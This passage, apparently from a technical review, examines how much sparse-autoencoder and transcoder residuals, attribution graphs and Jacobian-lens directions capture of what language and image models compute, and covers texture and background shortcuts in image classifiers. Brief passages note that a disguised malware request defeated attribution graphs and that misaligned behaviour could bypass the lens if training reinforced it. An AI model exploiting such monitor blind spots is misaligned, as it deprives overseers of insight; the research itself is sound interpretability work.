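For a small 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for a set of per-layer transcoders of the same total size. The completeness scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. Shi and colleagues suggest that the gap in replacement scores is larger because paths are shorter in the cross-layer graphs, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7 in the per-layer graphs. Rough arithmetic supports this. If each step in a cross-layer graph has a 0.80 chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all with probability 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, the figure is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40.

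So most of the improvement in the replacement score probably comes from having fewer steps, but shortening a path can hide steps that the original model takes. On a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders has a chain of seven Copenhagen features, some of which activate Denmark features, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph collapses the chain into features in the first layer. If the original model does pass the signal back and forth, the cross-layer graph is less accurate despite its better score.

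Neither score measures whether the connections in the graph are right. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing an activation and comparing the effects in the graph's version of the model with those in the original. One layer after the change, the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew over further layers.

Pruning adds to what the transcoder leaves unexplained, so the graph that a person reads has a larger unexplained part than the transcoder alone would suggest. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, counting pruned nodes as errors. With the default setting, the graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58.

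Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgment, which they call difficult to quantify, and they describe their published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The other three quarters does not measure the residual, because a graph can miss the explanation in ways that error nodes don't show. For example, when asked for the year the Second World War ended and given three options, the model picks "B" for 1945. The graph attributes the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". This is true but useless, because the model selects the right option through attention patterns that the method takes as given.

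| What is missing | What it is a share of | Size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with an SAE: loss not recovered | the rise in loss when zeros replace the activation | 1.8% |
| 18-layer model: reconstruction error | the outputs of the replaced layers | 11.5% |
| 18-layer model: one minus completeness | direct inputs to nodes, weighted by influence | 20% |
| 18-layer model: one minus replacement | paths from prompt to output, weighted by strength | 39% |
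| 18-layer model: different next token | test prompts | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: no satisfying insight | prompts tried | about 75% |

The four rows for the 18-layer model describe cross-layer transcoders of the same size, but their figures differ by more than a factor of four. The 50% comes from running the transcoder in place of the original layers without error nodes, so mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. This test also left out prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident, which makes it harder than a test on ordinary text. There is no formula for converting the figure in one row into the figure in another.

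### More latents and the floor

Engels and colleagues studied the residual itself in the most detail. They used published SAEs for three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 positions of each, because SAEs reconstruct early positions more easily. That left about 247,000 activations.

For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, they fitted a curve to SAEs that have about 60 active latents per token and differ in their total number of latents, W:

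FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The curve gives an FVU of about 0.31 for 16 thousand latents and 0.22 for one million, so a dictionary 64 times as large removes less than a third of the unexplained variance. The curve has a floor of 0.186. Halving the FVU above that floor takes about nine times as many latents, and coming within 0.01 of it would take nearly 50 million.

Gao and colleagues found a similar bend in their SAEs for GPT-4. Their curves fitted substantially better with a constant term, which was about 0.20 with 32 active latents per token and 0.18 with 128. They hadn't expected a floor, and one explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise. As a control, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian numbers, which have no features to learn. Shi and colleagues report that the error fell roughly as W^(−0.04) on the random numbers and as W^(−0.26) on activations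 from GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real activations. A mixture of structure and noise would flatten the curve in about the right way, though other dense signals might do the same.

Engels and colleagues extrapolated the floor beyond the dictionaries they measured, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible activation. Its FVU would be zero, but it would be useless as an explanation. The estimate also depends on what one extrapolates. When Gao and colleagues fitted the error to the computing power used to train the SAE, the constant was only 0.09. It seems safer to read the floor as a sign of strongly diminishing returns for current SAEs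 at a fixed sparsity than as a fixed share of the activation that no method can explain.

Larger models also seem to need larger dictionaries. At the same number of active latents, Gao and colleagues needed more total latents to reach the same error on larger models, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. The transcoders show a similar pattern. The one for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5% with 88 active latents per token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many latents and 235 active per token.

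### How much of the residual is predictable

A linear regression can partly predict an SAE's residual e from the activation h, which would not be possible if the residual were pure noise from the SAE. Engels and colleagues fitted the regression e ≈ Bh + b on 150,000 activations and tested it on the other 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance (R² of 0.15 to 0.72), depending on the SAE.

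The toy layer with three numbers shows how this can happen. If a summary always uses the mean for the third number, the residual is the third number minus its mean, and a linear regression predicts it perfectly. A linear regression can also predict the error from a whole direction that the SAE ignores, but it generally can't predict errors that arise when a latent crosses its threshold or picks up part of an overlapping feature.

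Another possible explanation, that the SAEs were shrinking everything, did not fit the measurements. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but shrinkage would give the predicted residual a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, and the actual value was about 0.5.

The linear part of the residual shrank as dictionaries grew, while in the middle layers the remainder stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear part contains features the SAE has not yet learned, along with some dense signal, and that the remainder consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces. Several results fit this account. A new SAE trained on the remainder left more unexplained than one trained on the linear part (an FVU of 0.59 against 0.54), and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better algorithm for choosing the active latents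 reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the remainder.

They also tested the method on artificial activations, using an SAE's own output as the data. When they added noise to mimic a dense signal or the SAE's mistakes, their two estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, where it found a remainder without any added noise. The split is therefore reasonable evidence about the residual's make-up, but it doesn't identify a single missing feature.

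According to the paper's summary, "about half" of the residual is predictable. As Shi and colleagues note, the R² behind this figure is an average over the coordinates of the activation, which needn't equal the share of the total variance. For example, if the errors in two coordinates have variances of 99 and 1, a regression that predicts the smaller error perfectly and the larger one not at all has an average R² of 0.5 but accounts for 1% of the variance. For one SAE with 16 thousand latents, though, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual had about the same length, so "half" seems right in that case. If the unpredictable part stays constant as the dictionary grows, it would make up roughly 70% of the residual at one million latents.

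This bears on the suspicion about shortcuts, because a residual that consists largely of the SAE's own mistakes is not a store of signals that the SAE overlooked. Omitting the residual still hurts the model's performance, however. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the residual back to the reconstruction, each part reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

### Missing the same contexts

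Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. Engels and colleagues predicted the squared length of a larger SAE's residual at each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's by a constant. The predictions were less accurate when the SAEs differed more in size, but they remained good. The linear part of the residual at each token shrank with more latents, while the rest mostly remained.

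The length of the residual was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. Accuracy was low in the first few layers, high through the middle and low again at the end. This is good evidence that omission depends systematically on context, at least for these families of SAEs.

We know less about what the difficult contexts have in common. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual's length from the identity of the token, the length of the activation, the number of active latents and the model's own loss. Each predicted it significantly less well than the full activation did, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. So rare words and text that the model predicts poorly don't fully explain the pattern. The theory suggests that rare combinations of features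 should be among the difficult cases, but these regressions don't test that directly.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose wording was disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals. In the graph, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they couldn't trace how the model came to refuse. They find this unsurprising because the prompt is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. This is only one prompt, but attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look strange, and people checking a model would particularly want to understand how it responds to them.

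When a transcoder lacks a feature, the model can also appear to lack a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the poems they investigated, the model had features for a rhyming word before it wrote the line ending in that word, which suggests planning. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word, and the graph looks the same in both cases.

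### Images and captions

Most of these measurements come from language models, but Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) also studied image models. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, they trained SAEs on the final embeddings of 30 image and text encoders, which are networks that turn an image or a text into one list of numbers. They scaled every embedding to length 1, so their residuals are best compared with one another, not with the FVUs above.

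Several of the encoders come in pairs, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. With 16,384 latents, 32 of them active, the residual for one version of CLIP was 0.31 for photographs in the COCO collection and 0.18 for their captions. With 128 active latents, it fell to 0.21 for photographs and 0.13 for captions. At 32 active latents, every image encoder had a larger residual on COCO than every text encoder, ranging from 0.30 to 0.41 for image encoders and from 0.16 to 0.28 for text encoders.

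A photograph usually shows more than its caption mentions, including the background, so a fixed number of latents might well cover less of it. But the captions seem to account for part of the gap between images and text. On another collection, CC3M, the same version of CLIP left a residual of 0.34 for images, which is almost unchanged, and 0.29 for text, which is more than half again as high as before. Bangachev and colleagues report only the total residual, which could equally come from backgrounds, fine details of the main object, or neither.

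### Size and importance

An FVU of 0.22 is compatible with a residual that contains many important signals or very few. A signal that occurs in one text in a thousand accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance, even if its magnitude when present equals the typical distance between an activation and the mean. The residual could contain about 200 such signals or none, and the FVU would be the same.

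Large components can also be unimportant. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Braun and colleagues took the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model and replaced its value with the value from another input. This had no effect on the model's behaviour, except at the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

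Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can affect the model differently. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs did at the same error. The size of the residual limits how much variance a hidden shortcut can account for, but not how much of the output depends on it.

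## What happens when the residual is removed or read

Researchers can test whether a network uses the residual by deleting it and seeing how the output changes, or by training probes on it to see what information it contains. Neither test is conclusive by itself, because deletion can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the deleted information, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

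### Random errors of the same size

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction deletes the residual, which nearly always does some damage. To test whether it does more damage than an arbitrary error of the same size, one can pick a point in a random direction that is as far from the original activation as the reconstruction is, run the model with each replacement, and compare the KL divergences from its usual predictions.

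In GPT-2 small, the SAE's errors are clearly worse than random errors. In a comparison on two million tokens, the divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for reconstructions of the residual stream as for the random errors, depending on the layer. (The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Its name has nothing to do with the residual of a reconstruction.) For SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

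Some simple explanations for the gap don't fit. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not close it, so shrinkage isn't the main cause. The ratio was still above two for nearly every layer after a replacement at a single position, so the gap doesn't depend on SAE errors at neighbouring positions reinforcing one another while random ones cancel. The gap was also no larger for rare tokens than for common ones. However, the gap at one layer predicted the gap at others, which suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs throughout the network.

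Perhaps random errors are too weak a comparison because they fall mostly in directions the model ignores. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. Suppose the later layers respond to only 200 of them. A random error then has about 26% of its squared length in those 200 dimensions, while an error made up entirely of features the model uses has all of it there. For small errors, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to this squared length, so the second error would cause nearly four times as much divergence. The 200 is invented, but the example shows that a ratio of four needn't mean anything strange is going on. The ratio could even be a good sign for SAEs, if they have learned the right directions and only get the strengths slightly wrong.

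This is unlikely to be the full explanation. If SAE errors always lay along the directions that matter, nearly all of them should be worse than nearly all random ones. In a test that compared the SAE error on each token with 500 random errors, many SAE errors did about as much damage as a typical random error, and many others did far more. Another proposed explanation is that the sparsity penalty removes some dense features, or groups of features that occur together. A random error changes every feature slightly, whereas the SAE would remove a few entirely, which may do more damage.

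On any of these accounts, the residual affects the model more on average than its size suggests, at least in the residual stream. The comparison doesn't show what the residual contains.

### Deleting and restoring error nodes

Researchers can delete the residual at chosen places in a computation by deleting error nodes from its graph. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues build such graphs from SAEs and delete a node by setting it to its average value over all the prompts for a task. Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream did much more harm than deleting those for the outputs of individual layers.

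Later experiments on Gemma 2 2B looked more closely at one of their tasks, subject–verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a plural verb such as "go" to match "girls". The experiments measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the nodes left in the graph give the right verb as large an advantage as the full model does, and 0 if they do no better than a model with every node set to its average.

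Averages of this score can mislead. A graph with about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83, but this fell to 0.53 after the experimenters excluded prompts on which the full model had only a weak preference. On such prompts the formula divides by a number near zero and can give extremely large scores. The graph worked on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so few individual prompts had scores close to 0.53.

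With the remaining prompts, the experimenters deleted the residual-stream error nodes at the last word before the verb in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness dropped to 0.13. They then kept the error nodes deleted but restored about 25 of the most important later latents, around layers 18 and 19, to their normal values. This brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the details of the deletion.

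Much of the error nodes' influence therefore seems to pass through features that later SAEs capture. The experimenters had guessed that the error nodes hold unfinished steps in computing "the subject is plural", and that an SAE captures this feature only once the computation is complete. They first expected that restoring a single plural-subject latent would be enough, which turned out to be wrong. The broader idea could still be right, but so could a more ordinary explanation, that the SAEs missed some features that feed into the later latents. Restoring those latents would help in either case.

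A more serious objection is that deleting so many error nodes may push the activations outside their normal range. Later layers would then fail because their inputs would be unlike any in training, and restoring the latents would merely repair the damage. This explanation seems incomplete, because inserting error nodes from a prompt with the opposite kind of subject moved the model towards the other form of the verb. Error nodes that carried no information about the subject shouldn't have that effect. The information could still be left over from a feature that the SAE captured imperfectly, rather than come from one it missed.

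Setting the error nodes to zero should usually move them further from their normal range than setting them to their average, and it did more damage when the experimenters deleted the error nodes of a few neighbouring layers. Yet restoration worked better after zeroing. With 100 latents restored in layers 16 to 19, faithfulness returned to 1.0. This is hard to explain if zeroing simply does more damage, and it isn't clear what else would explain it.

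The effect also seems to be spread over many layers. Deleting a few adjacent error nodes in the early layers left faithfulness above 0.8, and deleting labelled latents of similar estimated importance had about as little effect. Deleting the error nodes in all of layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. Networks often compensate when one component fails, so a small effect from one deletion doesn't show that the deleted node was unimportant.

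Researchers could better distinguish missing information from mere damage by restoring the linearly predictable part of the residual and the rest separately. Engels and colleagues did this and measured the model's overall loss, but measuring performance on a particular task would be more informative, because researchers know which information the task requires.

### Probes on the residual

The residual is calculated from the activation, so it can't contain information that the activation lacks. It might still make some information easier for a simple probe to find, for instance by leaving out signals that interfere.

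The researchers who ran the agreement experiments seemed at first to have found such a case. They gave Gemma 2 2B statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine" and trained probes to detect who was speaking, whether the statement was true, and combinations of these, such as whether exactly one of "Alice is speaking" and "the statement is true" held. Probes on the residual were more accurate than probes on the reconstruction, and slightly more accurate than probes on the full activation.

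But probes on the reconstruction were also very accurate, so the SAE had discarded little of the information. And the residual's advantage over the full activation disappeared in a wider set of tasks when the probes were trained with penalised logistic regression instead of the original algorithm. Accuracy rose generally, and probes on the full activation did best. The directions from the residual's probes were also less effective at pushing the model towards answering "True". The original result probably reflects how the probes were trained more than where the model keeps its information.

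Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a clearer loss in 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on prompts like and unlike the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect on both kinds. Probes that used about 20 SAE latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE itself had lost useful information, and the small number of latents was not the only problem. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones, so part of the loss probably came from the choice of training text.

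The evidence slightly favors a shortcut in the explained part rather than in the residual. The detector trained on the explained part worked on familiar prompts but failed on new ones, as a detector that had learned a shortcut would. Perhaps the SAE kept cues that go with harmful intent in the training prompts and dropped some of the more general signal.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on a much broader range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 classification datasets and added difficulties such as scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement. This is evidence against using SAEs to build better classifiers, but weaker evidence that SAEs lose information, because the latents could retain everything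 the ordinary probes use and still offer no advantage.

SAEs seem to keep a lot of information about common, well-represented properties, as they did for chess positions. The clearest loss appeared on unfamiliar data. These results all come from probes, and Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

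### Directions built from the vocabulary

The clearest measured gap between variance and use comes from an experiment of that stronger kind. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) split activations in Claude models into a part that corresponds to words the model might say and a remainder, then changed each part separately.

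Their tool is the Jacobian lens. Suppose one changes an activation at some middle layer by a tiny amount. The change affects the final layer's activation at the same position and at later ones, and for tiny changes the effect is proportional to the cause. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over a thousand short texts:

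J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ at or after t

A fixed step in the model converts its final activation into a score for every token. Combining this step with J gives one direction per token at each layer. Moving an activation in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output "spider" now or later. The averaging matters because in any one text a direction can affect a word for incidental reasons.

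The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so unlimited combinations of these directions could probably rebuild any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only positive weights and only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25. They find the combination closest to the activation, and subtracting it leaves a remainder. An SAE splits an activation into reconstruction and residual in the same way, except that here the dictionary comes from the vocabulary.

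The combination is a poor summary in terms of variance, because it never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions could explain.

### A small part with a large effect

In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. If it had chosen soccer, swapping the "soccer" and "rugby" lens directions would make it answer "rugby". Across fourteen categories, the chosen replacement always started outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap moved it into the top five on 88% of trials.

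To compare the two parts of an activation, the researchers needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. For example, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping the combination brought the replacement into the top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

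In this comparison, reaching the top five isn't the same as becoming the answer. The researchers also scaled every change to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the squared length has only about a quarter of the full length, so scaling it up makes its effect considerably larger than it would be at its natural size. The figures of 59 and 5 therefore compare the effects of equally large changes, not each part's share of the model's normal behaviour. But scaling can't explain the whole difference. In a related experiment, the researchers added a concept to the prompt's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, and the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

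Directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to affect which word the model outputs, so a better test is a two-step question, where the important concept is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the model's answer to 6.

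For 90 questions of this type, the researchers represented the unspoken concept by averaging activations from different prompts that implied it. A combination of 25 lens directions accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of this average's variance. This time, a swap counted as successful only if the model's top answer became the one that fit the new concept.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement in top five | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
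|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| Word-related part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The 28% in the second test is substantial, but it fell to 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from changing the relevant lens directions. The remainder therefore seems to influence the answer mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the word-related part. Error nodes in the agreement experiments apparently also acted through latents that SAEs later captured, so a signal omitted at one layer can affect behaviour and still be readable at later layers.

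Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the concept ("spider") with direct swaps of the answer ("eight") at different depths. The concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of "eight", so that swapping it changes the answer without any intermediate step.

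The evidence from open models is more mixed on this point. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. On some prompts, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well. In those cases, a general association, such as the "Frenchness" shared by France and Paris, could account for the effect.

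Reading words with the lens is easier to repeat. *J-Space* (2026) applied it to Google's Gemma 3 4B with a shortened spider prompt. "Spiders" first appeared at layer 21 of 34 and was the top word in layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts such as "legs" replaced it. Applying the model's final scoring step without J revealed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports using the lens to read intermediate concepts, but the article reports no swaps in Gemma, so it doesn't test the gap between variance and effect. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring how language models work internally, has lenses for several families of open models, which should make such tests easier.

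In these results, the part of an activation that words capture accounts for a small fraction of the variance but most of the measured effect on answers. This is evidence against the idea that the important part is whatever words leave out. Training an SAE to minimise squared error does little to favour the part that words capture, but SAEs still pick up some of it. Even after excluding latents that merely promote the next token, Gurnee and colleagues found that up to about 15% of an SAE's latents aligned with a few lens directions.

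However, the boundary between the two parts is rough, and some of the remainder can also be put into words. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so for the unspoken concept "photosynthesis" it could find only the fragment "phot". An experimental extension to whole words recovered such concepts and made it possible to swap one for another.

### What the remainder does

The remainder supports much of ordinary language processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the lens direction for that language with the direction for another, such as French. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence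 interrupted the Spanish.

"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of these tasks, even those the swap didn't affect. Finding a word there therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. The model can presumably write Spanish using another representation of the language.

Sometimes the word-related part doesn't contain the information until the model is asked about it. When the model continues a text with fixed-width lines, it has to keep track of the number of characters to know where to break each line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

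Instructions can also change one part without the other. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" rose much higher in the lens readings. A probe for Python code, from which the researchers had removed the word-related part, barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated a similar probe for tense, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

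The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Even over the widest range, this hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment judgments or finding an answer in a passage. But it reduced accuracy on two-step questions nearly to zero and seriously impaired translation, summarising and sonnet writing. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

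The SAE latents furthest from the lens directions give some idea of what else is in the remainder. Many track syntax or do bookkeeping. One responds to the variable in a loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to section headings in academic papers. A person could describe all of these, but a model's output would rarely need to mention them.

The lens may also miss some reasoning. Of 192 swaps that reused one concept for several kinds of question, 76 produced the intended answer at ordinary strength and 101 did at double strength. At ordinary strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the word-related part or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers.

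Whether the lens can reveal a shortcut may depend less on the share of variance than on whether the model uses explicit reasoning or routine processing. A model that has to combine "grass" with several other facts to reach an answer would probably use the word-related part, where the lens could reveal it. But an association between grass and cows, repeated in thousands of training examples, could become as routine as breaking a line at the right width. Gurnee and colleagues think misaligned behaviour could similarly bypass the lens if training reinforced it often enough. The line-break experiment shows that a model can reliably use a quantity the lens doesn't reveal, but it doesn't measure how often models use shortcuts in this way.

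## Backgrounds and textures in image classifiers: how often they are shortcuts

Image classifiers allow a more direct test than language models because researchers can edit a photograph. They can replace the grass behind a cow, or give the cow another animal's hide, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. There is strong evidence that classifiers use signals people tend to overlook, but it is less clear how often those signals are shortcuts. Few of the studies test whether a summary would omit these signals.

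### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known of these signals is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small pattern detectors across a picture. They made 1,280 test pictures by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this picture, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

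People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 78% of the time, and the other three networks chose it 57% to 83% of the time. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither.

ImageNet seems to encourage the use of small details. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and for 70% of ImageNet photographs the right class was among its top five answers. Because small patches are enough to do this well, training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn overall shape. The bias toward texture is not built into CNNs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50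 on the result, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

Later work found several problems with the test. The style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, including the background, so the picture shows more texture than shape. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), ResNet-50's measured preference for texture rose steadily as the background was gradually restored from plain white. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the "textures" include colours and pieces of outline, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

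### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid of blocks and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid destroys the overall outline but leaves large parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. They tested twenty people and twelve networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

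| | Large blocks shuffled | Small blocks shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

A network that recognised objects only by their texture should do fairly well on images with shuffled blocks, because each block keeps its texture. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on these images, so it must use more than texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

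That ranking of the cues is less certain than it looks, because the alterations were not equally strong. In the paper's checks, which used nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling small blocks left about 18% of the shape. Removing as much texture as shape might show that texture matters more than the table suggests. Shuffling also adds false edges where the blocks meet. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable, since both were tested on the same pictures. People lost about 2% of their accuracy on smoothed pictures and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so that network does seem to depend on texture more than people do, although part of its loss may be because it wasn't trained on smoothed pictures.

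Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the pictures and the score used in the original test. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made a new test in which each picture has only a shape or only a texture, and they scored networks by how high the right class ranks among all the answers. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new test and 0.77 on the old one. But the new score is close to 0.5 partly because they chose ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that people recognise by texture, and made the two kinds of picture about equally recognisable.

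Some standard CNNs follow texture when it conflicts with shape, at least in pictures that contain a lot of texture, and their performance drops more than people's when texture is lost. The evidence doesn't support the broader original claim that they recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. Newer training methods have narrowed the gap between models and people, and CLIP nearly closed it in Burgert and colleagues' test.

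None of this makes texture a shortcut. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and recognising the animal by its skin is unusual for a person but not obviously wrong. In some tasks it is the natural thing to do. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial and satellite pictures, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures, and smoothing did much more damage there. (On medical pictures, removing colour often did the most notable damage.)

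### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are better candidates for shortcuts, because a background is not part of the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted some of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same pictures, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class. In the Mixed-Rand pictures, it comes from a photograph of a random class, so it gives no information about the object's class.

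Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both contain cut and pasted objects, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on backgrounds better than a comparison with the original photographs does. Five networks trained on ImageNet got 91% to 97% of the originals right, 70% to 85% of Mixed-Same and 56% to 78% of Mixed-Rand. The gap between the two mixed sets was 6 to 14 percentage points. For the network with the best ImageNet accuracy, pasting the object onto another background of the same class lowered accuracy by 11 points, and changing the class of the background lowered it by a further 8. Someone who compared only the originals with Mixed-Rand would have attributed all 19 points to the background.

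Networks trained on only the nine classes had larger gaps, of 13 to 22 points. When the object was removed and the hole covered with more background, they still named the right class 42% to 46% of the time, compared with 12% to 21% for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger amount of data explained the difference, and neither explained much of it.

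In the paper, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched many backgrounds for each object. They also estimate that networks need the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that the network is right about the photograph but wrong about the same object on a random background. The true figure is probably lower, since this count includes objects that the network missed because of the cutting and pasting.

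### Newer models

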